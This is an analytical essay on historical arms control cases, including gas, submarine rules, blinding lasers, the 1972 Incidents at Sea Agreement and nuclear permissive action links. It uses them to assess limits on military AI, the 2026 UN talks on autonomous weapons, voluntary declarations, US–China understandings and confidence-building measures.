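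Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a limit obvious enough that enemies who can't negotiate may still settle on it. "No gas" is a focal point because any use of gas breaks it. "Only military targets" is a much weaker one because people on the ground can't tell a bomb that missed a factory from one aimed at the houses next door. Leaders could also keep gas locked in central depots, while the limit on bombing depended on every crew finding its target in the dark.

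### Limits on submarine warfare

Under the traditional rules of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do this, which left it very vulnerable, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It said the guns were purely defensive, yet it told captains to open fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if the submarine hadn't attacked. In February 1915 Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring that it might sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the passenger liner Lusitania and killed more than 1,000 people.

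American protests led Germany to bring back some restraint. In August 1915 it ordered its submarines not to sink passenger ships without warning, and attacks on merchant ships eased for the rest of the year. A powerful neutral country could therefore influence a state at war, but only until that state became desperate. In January 1917 Germany abandoned the limits in the hope of breaking the stalemate, and the United States joined the war against it in April.

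After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 only restated the old rules. When war broke out again in September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could now report a submarine's position by radio, and within weeks Germany was permitting some attacks without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

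The submarine rules collapsed because obeying them took away the submarine's main advantage and endangered its crew. Poor verification doesn't explain the collapse, since breaches were easy to see. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have worked better, but this is doubtful because several governments had already refused one and the German campaign of 1917 had shown how valuable the weapon was.

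### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. No army was using such lasers widely, but the technology was nearly ready. A Chinese company had already displayed one for sale, and the United States cancelled a laser programme that year.

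Relations between the great powers were unusually good in 1995, which probably helped them agree to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. They also gave up little, because the ban allowed "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, so armies could still disable an enemy soldier with a laser. They could also keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

The protocol banning blinding lasers has no inspectors, and a laser built to dazzle might be hard to tell from one built to blind. Even so, the ban has held. Scharre and Lamberth credit its narrow scope and its focus on a weapon's intended purpose. A rule based on a laser's power or wavelength might have become obsolete as the technology changed, which is what happened to the 1899 rule on gas projectiles.

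The ban's effect is less clear. Even without it, armies might have decided that blinding lasers weren't worth the expense and the public anger. But the cancelled American programme suggests there was some real interest in these weapons for the ban to restrain.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and aircraft from each side flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past the carrier USS Essex. Neither government wanted such an accident to start a war.

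American and Soviet delegations, made up largely of naval officers, met in Moscow in October 1971 and again in Washington the following May. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a summit on 25 May 1972. Relations were improving, and the two countries signed their first treaties limiting nuclear forces at the same summit.

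Neither navy gave up a ship or a weapon. Each agreed to limit how its crews behaved:

- Ships watching the other side's ships had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Commanders had to use agreed signals to explain what they were doing.
- Each side had to give mariners and pilots advance notice of dangerous activities.

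The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused, so the agreement left the distance to each captain's judgement. That made the limit on how close ships could come less clear, but the navies could still argue over incidents, because they exchanged information on them through their naval attachés and met every year to review them.

The number of serious incidents fell. The agreement survived the October 1973 war in the Middle East, when the American and Soviet fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean, and the much worse relations of the early 1980s, so warmer relations alone can't explain why it lasted. But it did not end all dangerous conduct. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement also did not stop submerged submarines from following each other.

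The agreement worked largely because both navies wanted their ships back undamaged and gained little from harassing each other. The officers who negotiated it knew from experience which manoeuvres were dangerous. Any captain could also see whether the other side's ship was keeping its distance, so neither side had to reveal secrets to check compliance.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology

Rivals can also help each other make weapons safer. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the correct code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock protects against thieves and rogue officers, but not against a president who orders a launch because of a false warning.

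The United States began fitting these locks after members of Congress visited bases in Europe in 1960 and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft under very light guard. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described the idea at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. The United States disclosed the locks' existence and purpose, but not their detailed designs. The Soviet Union also developed coded locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

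Jeffrey Ding, who also studied the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, argues that a state that wants a rival's weapons to be safer may still not share safety technology, because complex technology is harder to share. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech. Sharing a complex device requires practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so scientists from both countries have to work together closely. They need enough trust to do this without revealing the weapon's secrets or seeming to seek them.

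The early American locks were fairly simple, but by the 1990s designers had built them much more deeply into the weapons. The Clinton administration decided not to share the technology with China, for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. Russian and American nuclear laboratories, by contrast, built working relationships in the 1990s that let them cooperate on protecting nuclear material.

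The level of hostility doesn't explain these choices well. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when US relations with the Soviet Union were far worse than those with China in the 1990s. Besides complexity, another possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had many more weapons than China, so the United States had more to fear from a Soviet accident.

The recipient may also refuse help. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials worried that American technology inside a warhead might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon. A government that trusts its locks may also feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep them more ready to fire, which is the risk compensation that some race models predict. Still, an idea like McNaughton's has a major advantage over a treaty,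 since neither side has to check whether the other is using it. Each is safer with its own locks in place.

### Why did the US Navy withdraw its anti-ship Tomahawk?

The clearest early case of an armed force giving up a weapon that could search for its own targets is the US Navy's 1980s anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, a missile best known for attacking targets on land. The crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile then flew a weaving search pattern near the ship's expected position, searched for the enemy's radar signals and used its own radar to lock on to a target. People chose the area and the ship they hoped to hit, but the missile found and attacked a ship without further human action.

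The Navy withdrew the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The three competing explanations for the withdrawal are an arms control treaty, the end of the Cold War and doubts about the missile's reliability.

START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, probably did not cause the withdrawal of the anti-ship Tomahawk, though one common account credits it. The treaty limited long-range nuclear forces, and the anti-ship Tomahawk carried a conventional warhead. CSIS lists it separately from the nuclear version, which was for attacking land targets. People may have confused the two versions because President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear Tomahawks off American ships, also in 1991.

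Doubts about whether the missile would find the right ship are much better documented. The U.S. Naval Institute says the anti-ship version was short-lived because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The missile flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so it needed roughly half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, during which a ship travelling at 30 knots would have moved 15 nautical miles.

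The search pattern made up for some of this uncertainty, but it used fuel. Naval Gazing (2020), a naval history blog, estimates that searching cut the missile's effective range from 450 to about 250 nautical miles. It adds that if the missile attacked the first ship it detected, there was a good chance of hitting the wrong one, possibly a less important warship or a civilian vessel.

The end of the Cold War probably explains the timing. The Navy had known about the targeting problem for years and kept the missile while it faced a large Soviet fleet. Once that threat faded, a long-range missile that might hit the wrong ship was much less useful, and the Navy had more need for land-attack missiles. This explanation fits the dates, but it is an inference, because the published accounts are later judgements by naval historians and enthusiasts, not the Navy's own record of its reasons.

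The Navy also never gave up on an anti-ship Tomahawk. In June 2012 it announced plans to add new sensors and targeting software so that the missile could attack ships again, according to *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV*. The resulting Maritime Strike Tomahawk has a datalink and a seeker that guides it in the last part of its flight, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4*. The withdrawal is best understood as a long delay. It was restraint only to the extent that the Navy worried about sinking a civilian ship and not just about wasting a missile.

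### What made restraint last?

According to Scharre and Lamberth, the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon's military value is low compared with the horror or instability it causes. They can make the limit work when it is clear and practical to obey, they can see whether others comply, and few countries need to agree. Each side must also expect the other to respond in kind to a breach.

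The cases above are a rough test of these conditions.

| Case | Low military value | Clear line | Visible breaches | Few parties needed | Retaliation likely | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1939–45 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, between major powers | Yes, where the victim could retaliate |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | Uncertain | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, between Britain and Germany | Less than a year |
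| Submarine rules | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in either world war |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Uncertain | Yes, so far |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes, for harassment | Partly | Yes | Yes, two | Yes | Mostly |

Armed forces gave up little by obeying the limits that lasted. The limits on submarines failed even though breaches were visible, there were few parties and those parties feared retaliation. Clear limits also helped, though the American and Soviet navies managed with vaguer ones because they met every year to settle disputes.

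These cases are a weaker test of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions than they appear, because Scharre and Lamberth drew the conditions partly from the same cases. It is also easy to call a weapon militarily unimportant once armies have chosen not to use it. Germany did not know in 1915 that gas would fail to win the war. A better test would rate a weapon's value as it appeared before anyone knew whether the agreement on it would hold.

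Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, puts more weight on institutions and people. He draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. Norms that become part of institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. He also warns that many military uses of AI will remain prone to the "normal accidents" that Charles Perrow described.

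The Incidents at Sea Agreement supports the second lesson, since professionals on both sides understood the danger and met regularly. Ding's account of nuclear scientists also supports it. Maas's warning matters because the other conditions mostly concern deliberate breaches. Two governments could both keep a promise about AI and still have an accident that each might mistake for a breach, as Britain did when lost German bombers hit London.

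McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some analysts see nuclear arms control as a valuable guide to competition in AI, while others think it distracts from what is new about AI. He also notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years. The comparison is most helpful when applied to a particular use of AI.

### Can anyone verify limits on software?

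A promise of "no AI" would be much less clear than a promise of "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise by late 19th-century armies to use no industrial technology, which would have left unclear whether troops could travel by train. But governments did limit some industrial weapons, such as exploding bullets, without banning chemistry or factories. They could try to limit particular uses of AI in the same way.

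Verification is the bigger problem because a missile with advanced targeting software may look exactly like one without it. Scharre and Lamberth discuss four ways around this.

Inspectors could examine the code in a weapon, but this might reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A state could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much faster than building a hidden missile. Future tools might monitor the software continuously or check its behaviour without revealing how it works, but until they are reliable, inspections are a weak safeguard.

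States could restrict a machine's visible features, such as its size, range or weapons, and ignore its software. For example, governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They included conventional missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing banned missiles. Both countries had also complained that it did not bind China.

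States could agree on how an autonomous vessel must act near another country's ships, whatever algorithm it uses. The other crew could see whether it kept its distance, as crews could under the 1972 agreement. Software updates are a problem here too, because a vessel that behaved safely before an update might behave differently after it.

Large AI models need many advanced chips, and few companies can make them. In 2020 the United States used this bottleneck to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips. Such controls might slow the training of the most powerful models, but they would do less to limit the software that steers an attack drone, which can run on a small computer. They can also push the targeted country to build its own chip industry.

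### Which military uses of AI meet the conditions?

Autonomous ships are among the best candidates for an early agreement. A rule on safe distances and warning signals would require navies to give up little, and other crews could see whether a ship followed it. It would also build on an agreement that worked, and Scharre and Lamberth find that successful arms control often follows earlier successes. The rule would prevent some accidents in peacetime and in a crisis, but navies at war would probably ignore it.

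A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons meets different conditions. It is easy to state, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a government has little to gain from handing over the decision if it is confident that its forces could survive a first strike. Governments can't see whether a rival is complying, so fear of retaliation does little to enforce the ban. But a government that fears an accidental launch has its own reason to keep people in control, whatever its rival does. The ban is most likely to fail when a government fears that a first strike could destroy its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

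Small armed drones are much harder to restrict because they have been extremely valuable in Ukraine, they are cheap, and dozens of countries and armed groups can build them. A ban on all of them would at least be clear, and breaches would be visible on the battlefield. A rule that allowed drones but required a person to steer each one to its target would have the same weakness as the submarine rules, because jamming would put any military that obeyed it at too great a disadvantage.

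Software that recommends targets meets almost none of these conditions. Commanders value its speed, it runs on ordinary computers, and the line between analysing intelligence and choosing targets is unclear. An outsider can see that a strike has hit a school, but not whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or an hour reviewing the target. A rival would therefore find it very hard to tell when a limit on such software had been broken, let alone respond in kind.

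States might still share ways to make this software safer. Much as McNaughton described coded locks, an armed force could publish a method for testing whether operators trust a system too much, without revealing the system itself. Explaining how it had fixed a fault would be riskier, because an enemy might learn how to fool older versions. If Ding is right, the more complex exchanges would need engineers from both sides who already trusted each other.

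Timing also matters. States banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, when few officers had built careers around the weapon. But early on, nobody knows how valuable a weapon will be, so governments hesitate to give it up. Armed forces already rely on AI for target lists and drone guidance, so it is too late to ban those uses before they are fielded.

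## Have today's talks and agreements restrained military AI?

Governments have discussed limits on military AI in United Nations talks, in voluntary declarations and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. Such an agreement might have no effect on armed forces because it forbids nothing that anyone wants to do, or because the most heavily armed states stay out or sign and carry on as before. By the end of November 2026, governments had agreed on a lot of wording, but there was little public sign that any armed force had bought, planned or fielded AI differently as a result.

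### The expert group's text

The UN-backed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that states later expanded to include the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", meaning before anyone had decided whether it would be binding.

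The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report defines the weapons and confirms that international humanitarian law applies to them. It also requires control and human judgement to keep their use lawful, lists ways to reduce risk, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

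The experts were still working on the definition of an autonomous weapon on their last day. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that day how to read the newer wording. On the chair's reading, a weapon falls under the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It still does if it has been told what kind of object to look for, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

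Under this reading, a Ukrainian drone with target lock falls outside the definition because a person has chosen what it will hit, while one that searches an area for any tank falls inside. A weapon sent against a column of tanks that an officer has identified also seems to fall outside, even if the software decides which tanks to attack, though the Pentagon's own definition leaves this case unclear.

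Software such as Maven falls outside the definition, since it recommends targets but people order the strikes. This is a large gap, because the worst reported failures in Gaza and Iran involved target lists that people had approved.

The experts dropped a passage that might have helped the text address that problem. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine.

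The draft had also been stricter about how the weapons must perform. In August, the ICRC (2026) described it as requiring them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In den Bosch's summary of the final version mentions only a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects. The summary may omit other requirements, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

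The wording that survived may not create any new duties. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text restated obligations a state already had, and that human control did not mean constant, direct control of a weapon. Turkey also said that the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria wanted it to become that basis, and the two countries could accept the same text because they disagreed about its purpose.

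### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiating rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

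*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the most detailed account of what happened next, reports that supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another over the last two days to keep Russia and the United States on board. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outline.

| Stage | Wording under discussion | Effect of the wording |
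|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | States would have started work on a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and its result became uncertain |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" | New rules became optional |
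| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The result might not be a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | States would have decided its legal force later |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The mandate no longer mentioned negotiations or prohibitions |

Under the final mandate, an expert group has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. A News reports that the group could still recommend a binding protocol. The parties would then have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so Russia and the United States would each have another veto.

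*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

There is some reason for hope, because countries that could have blocked any agreement accepted a deadline and the aim of producing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president told reporters the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. But the experts have already spent three years drafting elements of an instrument. The mandate to "elaborate" one is very similar, and it keeps the consensus rule that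 allowed two delegations to weaken the last text.

### The case for and against binding rules

Support for binding rules has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of all its parties. By November, around 100 states supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

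The largest show of support came in October 2026, when 163 states backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, as the ICRC noted after the conference. The committee is a better measure of general opinion than the Geneva talks because no country has a veto there. But a resolution of this kind doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, and the gap between 163 and about 100 suggests that many governments will vote for an instrument without committing to a binding one.

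Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches", and Turkey's reading of the experts' text is one example. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. It contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee. Brazil's delegate added that the rules are late because armies are already using these weapons.

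Russia replied that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, presumably by hitting their targets more accurately. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that some other delegates also considered existing law sufficient.

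It is reasonable to be wary of detailed rules. Requiring a person to approve each engagement could disable a ship's missile defences, which have to react within seconds, unless the rule included a good exception. A limit on software would also be hard to verify, so it might mainly restrain the countries that intended to obey it.

But these reasons don't explain the American and Russian objections very well. The Pentagon says a person already makes its critical operational decisions. A rule requiring human review of targets chosen by AI would therefore change little today, but it would rule out some of the fully autonomous systems foreseen in American targeting doctrine. The simplest explanation is that both countries want to keep the option of using such systems.

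### Did rivalry block the treaty?

Countries' positions in Geneva did not follow the usual divisions between rivals. Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules. According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new binding protocol or were prepared to, although Ukraine has used some of the most autonomous drones in any war.

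An interest in developing the weapons explains these positions better than hostility does, though it doesn't explain them all. China supported a treaty even though it is developing the weapons too. It may have risked little by doing so, because it has favoured a definition so narrow that few weapons would meet it, and it could expect other countries to block the treaty anyway. Ukraine depends on foreign governments, many of which wanted a treaty, and it could also benefit if the rules bound Russia.

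Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for the weak result. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled and negotiated in bad faith, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts may be accurate, since a delegation can be constructive while steering towards a non-binding agreement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected what she described as an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate.

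Supporters could now write a treaty outside the convention, without Russia's consent. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and Docherty points out that states can agree on a treaty within 15 months. Løvold also recommends this approach. Russia warned in September that using another forum would be counterproductive, and Britain also prefers to stay in the present one.

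The landmine treaty, which took such a route, made the weapon disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks, although China, Russia and the United States never joined. In 2025 and early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it. Their withdrawal is much clearer evidence that tension between states weakens restraint than anything that happened in Geneva, because the governments openly gave the military threat from Russia as their reason for giving up a limit they had already accepted.

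### Voluntary declarations and summits

Voluntary commitments are quicker to agree on because governments don't have to ratify them. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it say they will, among other steps, review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service lives and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

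Just under 60 states had endorsed the American declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration's supporters first met in March 2024, in Washington. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI initiative that China announced in October 2023 as China's alternative to the declaration.

The declaration resembled existing Pentagon policies, so it probably changed little in the United States. It might have done more for smaller armed forces that had no policy on AI and could use it as a checklist. It also did not stop the United States, which wrote it, from changing course. The declaration calls for rigorous testing, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the Pentagon's main testing office.

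Governments have also made voluntary commitments at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. Companies, academics and civil society take part too. About 60 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" at the first summit, and about 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second, in South Korea in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in 2026, only 35 countries endorsed the "Pathways to Action". The United States and China did not.

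Horowitz and Kahn mainly blame the Trump administration's disruption of American alliances. They argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China also both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, quarrels between allies weakened this agreement more than rivalry between enemies did. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an informed judgement, and they quote no government that gave this reason.

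A change of policy in Washington explains the American absence more directly, since the Biden administration had endorsed both earlier documents. It can't explain China's absence, because China supported the 2023 document but had already declined to endorse the one in 2024. Some governments may also have feared restricting themselves while Russia and China moved ahead. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine when about 60 countries signed in 2023 and 2024, so this fear could explain the missing signatures only if it had grown since. The documents also moved from general principles towards putting them into practice, which may have made them harder for some governments to sign.

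Support for binding rules was rising in Geneva over the same period, so countries probably had not lost interest in limits in general. Some may have decided that their effort was better spent on a treaty. Others may not have wanted to annoy the United States over a document with no legal force.

The fall from about 60 signatories to 35 is also weak evidence of how armed forces behave. The commitments are mostly common sense, such as using AI in line with humanitarian law, and nobody can enforce them. A country that didn't sign in 2026 may test its systems just as carefully as before. The more practical loss could be the training and advice that such meetings offer less experienced countries. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summits could take over some of the work once done under the Political Declaration, with medium-sized powers in the lead.

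### What have the United States and China agreed?

The clearest understanding between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and reopen talks between their armed forces. When they met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

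The statement was only a sentence in two official summaries, with no inspections or procedures attached. Neither country is known to have ended a programme because of it. Both governments already had reason to keep people in charge, so it may have confirmed an existing restraint. It could still be useful, because a later leader who wanted to automate the decision would have to break a public promise.

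Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. China's account of the talks said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

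The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The American account comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who described the result on the television channel CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the commitment from the same interview ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI):

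- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision involving AI, including the choice of a single target. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and Bessent didn't define "major". Under the last version, an officer could order an operation and let software choose every target.

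China's account differs from Bessent's. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, has nearly the same wording. Neither passage mentions military decisions, and both describe a proposal by Xi, not an agreement between the two men.

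The American delegation in Geneva gave a third version in the same week. According to RBC-Ukraine, it told other states that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. "Discussed" is weaker than "agreed", but it comes from a newspaper report and a translation, so the delegation may have used a different word.

None of these accounts quotes a joint text. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents probably discussed human control, because both sides' accounts include it. But the claim that China accepted a limit on its armed forces rests on statements by American officials. After the 2024 meeting, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment.

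Even if Xi accepted everything Bessent described, the narrower versions would have prevented none of the attacks examined earlier. People approved the targets in Iran and, by Israel's account, in Gaza, and someone had to launch even the drones reported near Bakhmut. A useful limit would have to specify what the person approving or launching an attack must know, how much time they must have, and whether they must be able to stop it.

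The understanding also did not slow the wider competition. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global AI rules.

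Bessent said that agreeing on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. He may be right that agreement and competition can coexist, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while building more missiles. The chip rules could increase or reduce restraint. In the simplest race model, a larger American lead would allow the United States to be more careful, but any hostility the rules cause would make it less careful.

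### Measures that build confidence

Rivals who can't agree on limits may still be able to use confidence-building measures to reduce the chance that one of them misreads an accident as an attack. These measures need little trust to begin with, and a government can adopt them without a treaty, but it can also drop them whenever it wants to protest. Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, propose adapting the exchanges of military data that began in the Cold War. As they noted in 2024, Russia was still sending the United States information about missile launches after it had invaded Ukraine, so such an exchange can survive very bad relations.

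For AI, the data would come largely from tests. In red teaming, people try to make a model behave dangerously to find its faults. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely, for example with simulations or sets of questions. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could exchange the results without revealing how they built their systems. CNAS proposed further measures in 2021, such as marking autonomous vehicles so that other forces recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

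| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | After an accident, officers tell the other side quickly that it was not an attack | The other side may not answer, or may not believe them |
| Disclosure of known faults | A state explains in advance how a system can fail | An enemy could exploit the fault |
| Shared evaluations | States exchange results from tests they both accept | The results may reveal how capable a system is |
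| Joint red teaming | Experts from both sides watch how a model responds in a controlled setting | The version in service may have different instructions or software |
| Exchange of doctrine | Officers explain what they mean by "autonomous" and "human control" | Outsiders can't easily check whether forces follow the doctrine |
| Marking and off-limits areas | Autonomous vehicles identify themselves or avoid agreed places | Forces would probably stop complying in a war |

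Disclosing faults in advance could make an incident channel more useful. If an autonomous patrol boat fired on a foreign ship and its owner blamed a software failure, the other government would have good reason to doubt the explanation. The explanation would be more credible if the owner had warned a year earlier that the boat sometimes mistook a certain radar signal for an attack. But a government could also announce a fault in advance to excuse a deliberate attack. A record of real tests would make this deception harder.

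The shared evaluations carry a risk that Shoker and colleagues don't discuss. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning a rival's capability could make a very decisive race more dangerous. An exchange could avoid some of this risk by covering test methods and types of failure but not performance scores. Armed forces would also accept this more easily, since they hesitate to share technical details even with allies.

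Test results are also limited because, as Shoker and colleagues acknowledge, no team can try enough prompts to reveal everything a large model might do. In the simulated crises described earlier, a deadline or a change of language could greatly alter how often a model chose nuclear weapons. Two governments that watch a model behave well in an exercise could therefore become too confident about how it would behave in a crisis.

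The larger obstacle is that states have to see the same danger before they will join talks. Shoker and colleagues say it is difficult to get China to join military talks on problems that both sides should want to solve, and they hope shared tests would help states agree on which risks are real. Unofficial experts can also help prepare for official talks. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), an American and a Chinese author discuss what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

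### Has any agreement changed what armed forces do?

No public case in procurement, doctrine or deployment clearly shows that an agreement has restrained military AI. Clear evidence would be a force changing its behaviour soon after an agreement and citing the agreement as a reason in its orders, budgets or contracts. The evidence would be stronger if similar forces outside the agreement had not made the same change.
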